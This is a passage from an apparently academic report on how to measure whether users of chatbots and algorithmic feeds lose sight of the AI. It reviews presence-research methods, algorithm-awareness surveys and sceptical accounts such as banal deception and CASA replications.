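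The method's inventors acknowledge its weaknesses. According to *A Separate Reality*, people may forget to signal in the excitement of the moment, or signal because they think the researchers expect it. The method also assumes that presence is the normal state in a good virtual reality system, with occasional failures. Fewer breaks mean more presence only if that assumption holds.

To study what breaks are like, Rivière, Malo and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a BIP?*, sent 14 people up a virtual skyscraper to cross a plank between two lifts. A real plank lay under their feet. During the experience, the researchers played "I Will Survive" in the room, knocked on the door and called the participant's name, and quietly took the real plank away. In long interviews afterwards, they asked people to relive particular moments and describe them in detail. They identified 57 breaks, about four per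 person. The researchers had caused 37 on purpose, and the other 20 had causes such as a phone notification or a seagull with two heads.

On a standard questionnaire, these same participants reported what the researchers considered a good level of presence. People can evidently score well despite several interruptions, which supports Slater's complaint. The interviews fit his view less well, because they also took place afterwards and the interviewers still learned a good deal about how each break unfolded. But the interviewers had specialist training and knew when most of the disturbances had occurred. They also could not infer a break from a disturbance alone. One participant heard the music but took it for a sound from a building across the virtual street, so she experienced no break.

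To use break reports with a text chat, a researcher could ask users to press a key whenever it strikes them that they are dealing with an AI. This works only if users overlook the AI at first and later notice it. Virtual reality researchers can more or less take the equivalent for granted. Users who treat the chatbot as a tool throughout, as *Speaking to No One* suggests most people do, have no break to report. Users who are so absorbed that they never think about the AI also press nothing, so a count of zero could mean either that they were always aware of the AI or that they never were.

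The instruction must also not keep the AI in the user's mind, though it probably will. A researcher could estimate this effect by giving the instruction to only half the users, then asking everyone the single open question at a random moment. If many more instructed than uninstructed users mention the AI, the key presses partly reflect the instruction.

Researchers studying the feed would also have to decide what counts as a break. The woman might be irritated by an advertisement without thinking about why she is seeing it. She would need examples of what to report, and reading them would teach her to look for the ranking. Automatic records avoid this problem, but an app can record only that she opened a menu or hid a post, and most thoughts about an algorithm probably lead to neither.

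### Bodies and behaviour

Researchers can observe how people respond instead of asking them. Slater, Lotto and colleagues (2009), in *How we experience immersive virtual environments*, define presence as people's tendency to respond to virtual sensory data as if they were real, which is close to what this report calls the illusion of non-mediation. They argue that a questionnaire captures at best "reported presence", and they recommend comparing responses to a virtual situation with responses to its real counterpart.

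Physiological measures work best when the situation is frightening. The researcher attaches sensors, records a baseline for each person, exposes them to something alarming and looks for a change. *A Separate Reality* describes experiments in which researchers measured heart rate, among other things, as people stood by a virtual precipice or saw a fire break out in a virtual bar. People who saw the precipice as only a picture would have less reason for alarm. Slater and others have also looked for changes in heart activity and skin conductance at the moment of a break.

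To use bodily responses, a researcher would need an event that affects users differently depending on whether they are overlooking the AI, and most chatbot conversations contain no such event. The chatbot might suddenly refer to itself as a language model. A user who had been treating it as an acquaintance might then show a jump in skin conductance that a user with the AI in mind would not. The researcher would first have to show that the jump wasn't just surprise at an odd sentence. She would also get only one or two attempts per person, because each attempt reminds the user of the AI. With a feed, too much arousal comes from other sources. If a user's heart rate rises while she watches a clip of a skier falling, the rise has nothing to do with the ranking. The sensors can also interfere, and Schwind and colleagues cite earlier work in which the measuring equipment was the greatest cause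 of breaks in presence.

Behaviour is easier to record. *A Separate Reality* recounts an experiment in which participants stood in a virtual train station and, when the other travellers suddenly began to run, tended to run the same way. In a chatbot version, everyone would receive the same replies, but half would believe a person wrote them. A researcher could compare how polite the two groups are, how much they reveal about themselves and how often they take the advice. If the groups behave alike, people are responding to the chatbot in those respects much as they would to a person. But the groups might also behave alike because people treated the supposed person as a search box, and similar behaviour alone wouldn't reveal this.

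A promising variation uses language. Ochs and colleagues (2022), whose work the same review describes, recorded the speech of people playing a doctor who had to break bad news to a patient. A machine-learning system then used features such as sentence length to predict how much presence they later reported. A chat already produces a transcript, so users wouldn't have to wear anything. But researchers would have to train such a system on some other measure of overlooking the AI. If they used a questionnaire, the system would only learn to predict how users answer it.

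For the feed, the natural comparison is with the same posts arriving by another route. If the woman reacts to a clip exactly as she would if her cousin had sent it, she may be ignoring the selection, or the clip may be equally funny either way. Behaviour that requires awareness is more informative, such as searching for her sister's posts because she suspects the feed is hiding them. Its absence isn't informative, though, because plenty of people who know the feed is ranked do nothing about it.

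### Reaction times

A secondary task is something trivial the user does alongside the main activity. A tone sounds at unpredictable moments, and the user presses a button as fast as possible. Researchers usually interpret slower presses as a sign that the main activity is taking up more attention. Rivière and colleagues mention a study that combined these reaction times with heart rate, pupil size and skin measurements to detect breaks caused by outside sounds.

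The technique could work in a chat window or a feed with little change to the software. But a slow press shows only that the user is absorbed, and the woman could be absorbed in working out why the app keeps showing knees. The researcher would need a second condition, in which users are just as absorbed but have the AI in mind, and would have to show that presses differ between the two conditions. There is no obvious reason to expect that they would. The tone would also interrupt the scrolling.

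A related method needs no tone and instead uses the speed of people's reactions during the interaction itself. In *Investigating the Correlation Between Presence and Reaction Time in Mixed Reality*, Chandio, Bashir and colleagues (2023) changed how realistic and plausible virtual objects were, and found a relationship between presence and reaction time. The method is valuable because it doesn't depend on what users understand or remember. However, the researchers had not tested whether breaks affect reaction time, and they warn that the technique may produce no measurement in scenes with little interaction. That is a problem for feeds, where a user may watch for a minute and then swipe. In a chat, the time before a reply depends mostly on how long the user reads, thinks and types.

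### Matching instead of rating

Slater and colleagues borrowed another method from the study of colour vision. To find out how someone perceives a colour, a scientist can give them red, green and blue lamps to adjust until the mixture looks the same as the target. The person doesn't have to describe the sensation or rate how red the colour looks on a scale of one to seven.

In the virtual reality version, published in 2010, people first experienced the best version of a scene, with realistic lighting, a wide field of view, a headset and a virtual body that copied their movements. The researchers asked some people to pay attention to their sense of being there and others to their sense that the events were really happening. After some training, everyone entered a poor version of the scene and could improve one feature at a time. Each improvement had a cost, so people had a reason to choose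 carefully. They stopped when the original feeling had returned. The two groups made different choices, which suggests that they were attending to different feelings.

With a chatbot, the adjustable features might be a human voice, the word "I", a friendly tone and a memory for the user's name. The man could start with a bare version and add features until it felt like the original again. This would work well for learning which features make the chatbot seem like someone, but it would be a poor test of whether he overlooks the AI, because he can hardly forget what it is while switching its personality on and off.

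When applied to a feed, the method changes the awareness it is meant to measure. The woman has to adjust the ranking rules, and after trying several she will understand the selection better than she ever did on the bus. A later version, in which software proposes changes and the person only accepts or rejects them, would teach her less. But participants in that version chose whatever they preferred, so a researcher would learn which feed she likes rather than whether she notices the selection.

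*A Separate Reality* recommends combining the matching method with people's accounts in their own words. After a virtual rock concert, the researchers asked participants to write a short essay, then used software to sort the essays by how positive they were. Some women wrote that men in the audience had been staring at them, although nobody had programmed the virtual audience to stare. No standard questionnaire would have asked about that. Open accounts also suit research on AI, because the request doesn't have to mention AI. The researcher can ask the man how he chose his novel and see whether he mentions the chatbot and, if so, whether he describes it as a program or as someone with good taste. If he doesn't mention it, that would prove little, since people rarely mention their glasses when they describe their morning.

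### A model with two states

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why timing matters. Suppose a chatbot user is always either overlooking the AI or keeping it in mind, and can switch once per turn (one message and its reply). A user who is overlooking the AI notices it with probability 0.1 per turn, and a user who has noticed it goes back to overlooking it with probability 0.3 per turn. Slater and Steed used a similar two-state model for their counts of breaks.

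Over a long conversation, the flow between the states has to balance. If *x* is the share of turns on which the user overlooks the AI, then 0.1 × *x* must equal 0.3 × (1 − *x*), which gives

*x* = 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75.

Users overlook the AI on 75% of turns. A reminder makes them notice it again, but they have a 0.3 chance of lapsing on each turn, so the effect lasts about 3.3 turns (1/0.3) on average. Half of users would lapse within about two turns. Reminding them every tenth turn would lower the share of turns on which they overlook the AI only from 75% to about 56%.

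Now compare that user, A, with two others.

| Invented user | Chance of noticing, per turn | Chance of lapsing, per turn | Turns spent overlooking the AI | Breaks per 100 turns | Average life of a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 75% | 7.5 | 3.3 turns |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 25% | 7.5 | 10 turns |
| C | 0.01 | 0.03 | 75% | 0.75 | 33 turns |

Even a questionnaire that recovered exactly the share of time users overlook the AI would give A and C the same score. Yet a reminder lasts ten times as long for C, which matters a great deal when deciding how often to show one. Counting breaks separates A from C but not A from B, who overlooks the AI a third as often. The advocates of measuring during use are therefore right that a total isn't enough, but they need more than a count of breaks.

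Researchers could estimate both probabilities by reminding everyone of the AI at the same point, then asking different people the single open question after different numbers of turns. If everyone were like A, 70% would still have the AI in mind after one turn, 52% after two and 31% after five, and the figure would eventually settle at 25%. That final level is the share of time people have the AI in mind, and the speed of the decline shows how long a reminder lasts.

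With real users, the probabilities should vary from turn to turn, because people will notice a chatbot more when it recommends a novel that doesn't exist than when it gives an ordinary reply. Two states may also be too few. One participant whom Rivière and colleagues interviewed felt that her body was in the real room while everything she saw was virtual. In 37 of the 57 breaks, people used some strategy to return to the experience, such as concentrating on the task or deliberately ignoring the disturbance. One who saw the screen go black explained, "I didn't ask myself too many questions, I just kept going." A user who is enjoying a conversation may treat a notice about AI in the same way, and would then be much more likely to lapse than one who found the notice useful.

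## The view that users lack knowledge of how their feed is selected

The presence researchers assume that users know about the technology and lose sight of it. *Algorithm awareness* means knowing that software selects and orders what one sees, and roughly how. Researchers who study it start from the simpler possibility that many users never had this knowledge, in which case a reminder would not work. Someone who believes her feed contains everything her friends post is misinformed, not in a state of presence, and telling her the facts might be enough.

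### Forty Facebook users

The most vivid evidence for this view comes from *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (2015), a study done when a Facebook feed consisted largely of posts by friends. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, all but one of whom used the site at least once a day. The researchers asked each of them to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something that all her friends could see, and then asked whether the post would appear in their own feed.

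Twenty-five people, or 62.5%, did not know that Facebook held posts back. When they missed a post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

Most of the other 15 had worked out for themselves that the feed was filtered. Twelve had noticed that they saw much more of some friends than of others, and seven reasoned that nobody with hundreds of friends could be seeing everything. The people who knew tended to be more active on the site. All seven who managed a page or group knew, probably because Facebook told managers how many people each post had reached. None of the six who had never adjusted their feed settings knew. People evidently don't learn about the filter just by using the site for years, since neither years of membership nor number of friends made a detectable difference, though a sample of 40 could only reveal large ones.

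The researchers then showed everyone FeedVis, a program they built for the study. One column contained the posts Facebook had put in the participant's feed over the past week or less. A second contained everything the participant's friends had posted, with the hidden posts on a white background. Another view sorted friends by how much of what they posted appeared in the feed.

Fifteen of the people who hadn't known about the filter were very surprised by the length of the second column, and one compared it to waking up in "the Matrix". Eleven found they had been wrong about particular friends. Most of them had thought the friends didn't post, and a few had thought the friends had left Facebook. Some participants had taken a friend's silence personally. The study's title comes from a participant who never saw a certain person's posts and had concluded that they weren't close.

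That participant treated a filter's output as a friend's behaviour, which exactly fits the definition of the illusion of non-mediation. The mistake happened because the participant didn't know the feed was filtered, and it didn't require a big screen, a humanlike voice or a lapse of attention. For this kind of mistake, the knowledge view explains everything that the presence view does and makes fewer assumptions.

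The anger mostly faded. When the researchers let participants correct the algorithm's choices, they moved an average of 43% of their friends into a different category, but only 17% of the posts. By the end, 21 of the 40 had come to appreciate the filter, since much of what it hid was trivia such as birthday wishes between other people. Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email, and 83% reported using Facebook differently. Some had switched to chronological order, and others had become choosier about what they "liked". Satisfaction had stayed the same or risen for 24 of the 30. One participant had left Facebook because she felt she had been lied to.

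The study had no comparison group, and people who have just spent up to three hours discussing their feed with researchers may feel obliged to report a change. The 62.5% figure also comes from a small group in Illinois more than a decade ago, so it cannot be used to estimate how many people are unaware now.

### Rating yourself and taking a test

Long interviews are impractical for thousands of people. The quickest alternative is a survey that asks people how aware they are of algorithms. Anne-Britt Gran, Peter Booth and Taina Bucher did this with internet users in Norway in *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware*. According to a summary by Grant (2021), 41% reported no awareness and another 21% reported low awareness.

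Gran and colleagues also asked what people thought of recommendations, targeted advertising and personalised content such as news feeds. They used a statistical method to sort respondents into six groups: the unaware, the uncertain, the affirmative, the neutral, the sceptic and the critical. The unaware were the oldest group on average, while the critical were younger, better educated and hostile to all three uses. People who reported more awareness had firmer opinions, whether positive or negative.

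Self-rated awareness depends heavily on vocabulary. A user who has never connected her app's choices with the word "algorithm" might say in a survey that she has no awareness of algorithms.

The Algorithmic Media Content Awareness (AMCA) scale is more specific. Zarouali and colleagues introduced it in *Is this recommended by an algorithm?* (2021) and tested it for Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. It has four dimensions. For the woman's feed, the first, content filtering, covers whether she knows that software picks her posts, and the second covers whether she knows that it decides automatically. The third covers the interplay between user and algorithm. For example, watching one knee video to the end will probably bring her more. The fourth covers ethical questions, such as whether the selection could be biased.

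The AMCA still produces an average rating rather than a count of correct answers. This leaves it open to Mel Slater's complaint about presence questionnaires, because an item that describes filtering may itself give respondents the idea.

A test avoids some of this. *When knowing more means doing less* (Chung, 2025) uses Dogruel and colleagues' definition of algorithm literacy, which includes being aware that algorithms are in use, knowing how they work, being able to evaluate their decisions critically, and having the skills to cope with or influence them. The scale Dogruel and colleagues built covers only awareness and knowledge, with 11 questions on each. All the questions have right answers, and people can say that they don't know.

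They chose the questions using *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that places people and questions on the same ruler. In the version they used, called a Rasch model, the chance *p* that a person answers a question correctly depends only on the person's ability, *θ*, and the question's difficulty, *δ*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*

If a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, they have a 50% chance of answering correctly. That chance is 73% if their ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. A question that nearly everyone gets right is therefore almost useless for distinguishing between people's abilities. The team dropped one such question after 97% of respondents correctly answered that algorithms do not use our dreams as data. It also dropped questions that were as difficult as better ones, so that the remaining questions were spread across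 the range of difficulty.

In a 2019 survey of 1,041 German internet users, the average score was about 6 out of 11 for awareness and 5 out of 11 for knowledge. People with higher scores were better at guessing which video YouTube would play next for an imaginary user. This makes the scale more convincing, because feeling well informed isn't enough to predict what a recommender will do.

### Who feels well informed

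Self-ratings are not interchangeable with knowledge tests, because confidence does not always rise and fall with knowledge. Chung (2026), in *Confident kids, cautious elders*, measured both in 1,205 American adults. Younger people rated their own understanding of algorithms significantly higher than older people did, but measured awareness was essentially flat across age groups.

Chung's explanation is that people mistake familiarity for understanding. Someone who has used TikTok every day for years finds it easy to think about, and that ease feels like knowledge. Consistent with this, the more platforms people used daily, the more their confidence exceeded their measured awareness, and daily platform use accounted for a meaningful share of the link between age and overconfidence. Chung acknowledges that a survey taken at one moment can't show that heavy use causes overconfidence. The survey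 does show that young people are more confident than equally knowledgeable older people, but deciding whether the young are overconfident or the old are underconfident requires a standard for how confident a person with a given score should be.

Ofcom, the British media regulator, found a similar mismatch in online skills generally. In the survey of 7,533 adults behind its *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), 89% were confident online. When Ofcom tested whether social media users could spot a fake profile, those aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to misjudge it, at 17%, despite being very active online.

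Some of the young Norwegians who reported high awareness may therefore have overrated themselves, and some of the older ones who reported none may have known as much as the young people did. It is hard to say how much of the apparent gap between generations would remain if their knowledge were tested. In the German survey, which did test people's knowledge, younger people scored higher, but the relationship with age was weak.

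### How many people recognise AI now

The most quoted recent figure comes from Gallup's (2025) survey of 3,975 American adults in late 2024. Only 36% said they had used a product with AI in the past week, but 99% had used at least one of six common products that contain it. These include navigation apps, social media feeds and virtual assistants, according to Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (2025). Gallup concluded that almost two-thirds of Americans use AI without knowing it.

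This view may be too strong, because people can know that software ranks their feed without calling it AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026, which suggests that many people use the term more narrowly. When asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten people mentioned chatbots and only 3% mentioned search engines. Social media feeds were not among the answers that at least 3% of people gave. Although 96% had heard at least a little about AI, 34% thought they interacted with it less than several times a week. Many of those people probably open a ranked feed every day.

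Search summaries are easier to recognise because they are visibly written by an AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 60% of adults say they read them, 30% say they don't and 10% aren't sure. The 30% may include people who read the summaries without realising that an AI wrote them, but the survey can't identify these people.

The wording is a bigger problem for questions about feeds. Verasight's *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes* (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults and found that only 20% said they "always" see AI there. If the question was about ranking, "always" is close to the right answer for anyone who uses a ranked feed. But most people were presumably thinking of AI-generated pictures and videos, in which case "sometimes" is a sensible answer. The 80% who said they see AI at least sometimes therefore can't be used to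 estimate algorithm awareness.

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, while the heaviest users leaned slightly the other way. About seven in ten people expressed a preference, which suggests that the distinction at least made sense to them when they were asked about it. It doesn't show that they knew which kind of feed they had. People who know that ranking exists also may not know how to change it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which 44% of YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button was meant to influence their recommendations. Ofcom found that British children increasingly rely on personalised feeds and AI content but have a limited understanding of how they work, according to MLex's *UK children increasingly rely on personalized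 feeds and AI* (2026).

The question about Sarah's post is better than most of these because it has a right answer and doesn't use the words "AI" or "algorithm". Surveying a few thousand people with an updated version would be cheap. The new version would have to cover videos by strangers as well as posts by friends, since strangers now supply much of what people see.

### Young adults who knew more and meant to do less

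If missing knowledge is the problem, people who have the knowledge should behave differently. Chung's 2025 study tested this with 348 Americans aged 18 to 25, using the AMCA scale with an added dimension on the motives behind algorithms. Higher scorers considered social media content less reliable (a correlation of −0.40). But they were less likely to say they would act against misinformation, for example by posting a warning, sharing counter-evidence or reporting the post (−0.23). A more complex statistical model also linked higher scores to weaker intentions to seek out opposing views, though the simple correlation was close to zero.

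Chung suggests that the explanation may be *algorithmic cynicism*, a feeling that nothing one does will affect the system. This is a guess, because the survey did not measure cynicism. The survey measured people's intentions, not their actions, and it can't establish cause. A correlation of −0.23 means that knowledge accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those intentions.

Part of the result has a less gloomy explanation. People who understand feeds may know that ranking systems often treat comments as a sign of interest, so an angry correction can spread the post it corrects. Scrolling past is then a reasonable choice, though this wouldn't explain a reluctance to report false posts to the platform. Still, willingness to correct strangers is an odd test of whether knowledge protects the person who has it. A more direct test would be whether people who know more are less likely to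 conclude from a third knee video in their feed that knee surgery is common.

By contrast, the earlier paper *The algorithmic knowledge gap within and between countries* (Chung and Wihbey, 2024) found that people with more algorithmic knowledge were more inclined to act against misinformation. The 2025 study covered only young adults, so the relationship may differ with age, or one of the two findings may not hold up. It is too early to conclude that teaching people about algorithms makes them active or that it makes them give up.

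The two studies also disagree about whether heavy users know more. Chung and Wihbey found that they did, as Eslami and colleagues had in 2015, but among the young adults in the 2025 study, heavier use went with lower scores. This may be partly because heavy use no longer gives people the clues about ranking that it once did. All 15 of the Illinois participants who knew about the filter posted on Facebook themselves, and many had figured it out by comparing what they saw with what they knew about their friends. People watching strangers' videos can't make that comparison. People also seem to be posting less. Ofcom reports that 49% of British adults on social media now actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024, though it warns that a change of method makes the trend only indicative.

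### Knowing about the ranking and having it in mind

Suppose the woman on the bus answers all 22 questions on the German test correctly. She would presumably do so again the next day, since a reliable knowledge test should give similar scores from one day to the next. Momentary awareness changes from minute to minute, so a good test of standing knowledge will miss it. In the two-state model, users as different as A and B could both have had full marks.

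Defenders of the knowledge view can reply that knowledge is still a precondition for noticing. In that model, a user who doesn't know that a filter exists has almost no chance of noticing it on any given turn, however strange the posts become. Some of the follow-up answers in the study by Eslami and colleagues support this. A person who has become "more selective about clicking 'like'" because of how it will affect her feed must be thinking of the algorithm at least when she decides whether to click.

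A researcher could test whether knowledge makes users more aware of ranking by teaching a random half of a group how it works. Over the following weeks, the researcher would ask everyone a single open question as they scrolled. If the trained half mention ranking no more often than the rest, knowledge does little to make users aware of it in the moment. Some researchers already study conditions closer to everyday use. *Being literate, behaving literate?* (2026) combines a survey of German adolescents with focus groups and a diary they kept on their phones.

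Lack of knowledge explains less about how people respond to chatbots, because people who open ChatGPT usually know that it is an AI. Yet in interviews with about 20 long-term participants, Ofcom's researchers found that some seemed to treat AI as a person, "often unconsciously". Teaching them how language models work might change that, but they already knew they were using an AI, whereas most of Eslami's participants did not know that an algorithm selected their feed.

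The scales also measure general knowledge, while detecting influence usually depends on knowing particulars. FeedVis showed people which of their friends' posts Facebook had hidden. Participants who already knew about the filter reported much the same changes in their behaviour afterwards as those who had not known, and they said they had learned things from the program that Facebook's own pages did not tell them. The man who bought the novel could answer every question correctly on a test about chatbots, including one on whether companies can pay for recommendations, and still not suspect that this recommendation was paid for. General knowledge might prompt him to ask, but he would find out only if the chatbot answered honestly.

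## The view that users have not forgotten they are using AI

Sceptics think most users know they are using AI, keep it in mind well enough, and respond socially out of habit, for fun, or because talking is the easiest way to get an answer. The man who bought the novel, for example, may have had the AI in mind throughout and thanked the chatbot only because he thanks everyone. If the sceptics are right, researchers have no lapse to measure, and any harm that chatbots and feeds do must have another explanation.

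The sceptics' best argument is that people know something "well enough" if it comes to mind when they need it. A shopper who knows that supermarkets put expensive brands at eye level hasn't forgotten it just because she doesn't think about it in every aisle. It matters only if she fails to think of it at a moment such as choosing between two brands. Likewise, the woman on the bus could laugh at clips all day with little momentary awareness of the ranking and come to no harm, provided she remembers it before she concludes that everyone her age is having knee surgery. Sceptics therefore need evidence that the knowledge comes to mind at such moments, which is harder to get than evidence that people have it.

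### Deception without a mistake

In *Deceitful Media* (2021), the media scholar Simone Natale used the term *banal deception* for deceptive mechanisms that are so much a part of how a technology works that users don't notice them or don't think of them as deception. Cinema is the standard example. Natale (2024) argues in *Digital media and the banalization of deception* that filmgoers see still images as continuous movement, although they know they are watching a play of shadows. Similarly, the designers of a voice assistant choose a voice that makes people comfortable, without trying to convince anyone that the assistant is human. Natale also cites research on Replika, a companion chatbot whose users can become strongly attached to it while knowing that it is software.

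This supports the sceptics against the claim that a social response must involve mistaking a machine for a person. It helps them less on influence detection. A filmgoer can't see the gaps between the frames by trying harder, and a user with source knowledge may still follow a warm voice's advice more readily than a flat one's without realising that the voice made a difference.

Users take part in *artificial sociality* more knowingly than talk of forgetting suggests. Natale and Depounti (2024) use the term in *Artificial Sociality* for technologies that create an appearance of social behaviour. They point out that people can treat an AI as a social partner while everyone openly acknowledges that it isn't human. Some may enjoy the conversation precisely because it isn't with a human. Years of using messaging apps have also accustomed users to typed conversation.

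However, users who take part willingly may still not be in control. Replika sends users encouragement they haven't asked for, to seem spontaneous, and Natale and Depounti doubt that people can fully control a system whose designers want it to seem to have its own personality. *The ‘illusion’ of social AI*, a Loughborough University press release on their later work, reports their argument that companies deliberately cultivate the illusion of friendship to increase use. One of its examples is Spotify's "AI DJ", which has a friendly human voice. A listener can know that the DJ is artificial, like it anyway, and never consider that the voice is meant to keep her listening.

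Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, use "banal deception" differently, to mean false or misleading answers from ChatGPT. They surveyed 220 people, interviewed 12 of them, and found that users became more cautious after encountering such answers. This is consistent with users keeping the tool's limits in mind, although they could report only the bad answers they had noticed.

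### A real conversation

Denis (2026) gives a philosophical version of the sceptical view in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*. Denis thinks conversation is more like chess than like weather. A computer model of a storm only simulates a storm, because it doesn't make anything wet, but a chess program really makes moves, and a computer that multiplies two numbers really calculates. Conversation consists of addressing someone, responding, taking up what the other has said and changing direction as a result. When a researcher objects to a chatbot's argument, the chatbot's next reply takes the objection into account, whereas a book stays the same when its reader objects. Denis therefore considers the exchange a real conversation, even if the chatbot is not conscious.

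If Denis is right, a chatbot is a partner in conversation, and a user who treats it as one is not confused. In that case, researchers can't infer from conversational behaviour alone that the user has forgotten they are using AI. Denis accepts that people may still have illusions of being understood, and that a chatbot can apologise without expressing remorse or make a promise without committing itself to anything. The man really did discuss novels with the chatbot, and it did respond to what he said about his tastes. He would be mistaken only if he assumed that it vouched for its recommendation as a friend would. Denis has no data on how often users assume this.

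In *Localizing the Political Power of Technological Objects*, the sociologist Nils Klowait starts from observation instead, and objects that Reeves and Nass's media equation treats social responses as automatic and ignores how people interpret their situation. In one project, Klowait and colleagues built an AI that explains things and adjusts to signs of whether the listener has understood. It worked well only when people engaged with it as a partner in the explanation, which depended partly on the screen layout and on their own assumptions. Automatic responses should not depend so much on how people interpret the situation.

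Another of Klowait's examples, an automated telephone survey, supports the sceptics less well. The survey used a human voice, and many people mistook it for a real interviewer, so they can't be examples of people who knew they were dealing with a machine. The survey's rigid timing left people so little room to speak that the call resembled an interrogation. How they made sense of the call mattered here too.

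### Politeness to computers, thirty years later

Reeves and Nass claimed that everyone responds socially to media, "automatically and unconsciously", whatever their experience. They argued that the human brain evolved when only living creatures showed rich social behaviour, and that a few decades with computers are far too short for it to adapt. If they are right, the effect should be as strong now as it was in the 1990s.

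In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) tested this by repeating the experiment in which people rated a computer tutor. The computer presented 20 facts about American culture and then gave a 12-question test. It told all 132 participants that they had got the same eight questions right, and it praised its own teaching. Afterwards, 74 participants rated the computer on that same machine, and 58 rated it on an identical one in the next room. Heyselaar combined their 21 ratings into a single score.

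The original study had only ten people in each group. Those who used the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, and those who used a different one gave it 4.5. In the replication, both groups averaged 5.7. The original gap was about one and a half standard deviations. The replication was easily large enough to rule out a gap close to that size, but it could have missed one of a third of a standard deviation.

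Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them, and expects the effect to fade for chatbots too. In one study that Heyselaar cites, people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable each time. But a failed replication doesn't show whether an effect has faded or never existed, and a study of 20 people can easily produce a large difference by chance. Heyselaar also raises a third possibility, that people used to cloud storage assumed the two computers shared their data and so were polite on both.

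The result counts against the idea of a universal reflex, but it is weak evidence about chatbots. The computer in both studies had no voice, face or name, called itself "this computer" and never mentioned feelings. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that chatbots are still new and give people much richer social cues, so the effect should still apply to them. The replication is also a problem for sceptics who think people are polite to machines out of habit, because they have to explain why the habit didn't appear here.

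Better evidence for the sceptics comes from studies that compare machines with people. *One size fits all?* found that participants did not show robots the consideration they showed humans, even after the researchers had adapted the task to suit robots. In *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations*, Lew and Walther (2022) varied the text of an online shopping chat and whether the seller was a human or a chatbot. People found both kinds of seller most credible when they replied quickly and responded to what the customer had said, but consistently found the chatbots less socially attractive. They seem to have judged usefulness by the same standard for both, while keeping the difference in mind when judging how likeable the seller was.

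### A chatbot called Sam

Researchers can also keep the chatbot the same and change what people believe about it. As Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues had 22 adults chat with two identical chatbots about their health, work, social life and goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. People wrote more to Sam, found Sam more comforting and thought Sam more capable of feeling and acting. They rated D12 slightly friendlier, and they did not trust either significantly more.

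Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too, which weakens this as evidence that belief about the partner matters. Laban attributes the effect to the introduction instead. A presence researcher could say that a human name and role produced social responses in people who knew Sam wasn't human. A sceptic could say that they were playing along, perhaps because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Participants who suspected Sam was a chatbot may also still have been unsure, and someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that Sam is human has a reason to make more effort. A study of 22 people can't settle which explanation is right.

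A larger experiment gives clearer evidence about belief. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 334 students in Germany exchange answers to personal questions with an unseen partner. The partner's answers had been written in advance, some by people and some by a language model playing fictional students. Regardless of the source, the researchers told about half the participants that their partner was human and the rest that it was an AI. Participants then chose from nine pictures of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the partner.

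Final closeness averaged 4.17 with a partner labelled human and 3.72 with one labelled AI, and people also wrote less to the partner labelled AI, so belief does affect how people respond. But they still grew closer to a partner labelled AI. Closeness rose by 1.03 steps over the main part of the exchange, compared with 1.21 for the human label, so over half of the final gap was there before the main questions began. The AI label seems to have reduced closeness at the start more than it slowed the growth that followed.

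None of this requires users to forget that they are using AI. Readers can likewise feel closer to a character with every chapter without forgetting that they are reading a novel.

### Could anything refute parallel processing?

Presence researchers can answer all these results with the International Society for Presence Research's suggestion that knowing and perceiving run in parallel. They can say that the social response comes from the part of the mind that doesn't register the technology, so a user's statement "I know it's only a program" is not evidence against presence. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) supports something similar when it notes that people in the early experiments followed social rules even while denying that computers deserved such treatment.

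It is hard to see what result would count against the presence theory. If people respond socially to an AI, its proponents can say that perception overrode knowledge, and if people don't, that presence was weak on that occasion. Because the theory fits both results, it explains neither. To be testable, it has to predict something that explanations based on play and habit don't.

*Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) cites studies in which people's ratings did not distinguish a chatbot from a human, yet software could tell the two apart from activity in brain regions that people use to think about other minds. Brain activity can therefore reflect that a partner is artificial even when people's ratings do not. The presence view needs evidence of the opposite, where people correctly report that they are using an AI but their perception does not reflect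 it.

Behaviour may be easier to test. Suppose users rate a chatbot more kindly when they type the rating to the chatbot itself than when they use a separate form. A researcher could try to change this difference in three ways.

| Why users are kinder | If they are distracted | If they earn money for accurate ratings | If something reminds them that it is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play: they are enjoying a pretence | Kindness shrinks, since pretending takes effort | It shrinks | Little change, since they had the AI in mind |
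| Habit: they follow a routine with the AI in mind | It stays or grows | It shrinks, perhaps slowly | Little change |
| Presence: part of the mind does not register the AI | It stays or grows | Some of it remains | It shrinks for a while |

The prediction about effort comes from Reeves and Nass, who say in a passage Heyselaar quotes that deliberately treating things as human is hard work and tends not to happen when people are tired. Distracting users should therefore distinguish play from habit and presence, and reminding them that they are using AI should distinguish habit from presence. The presence view would be hard to defend if users who already had the AI in mind were just as kind as those who didn't, and if reminding the others made no difference.

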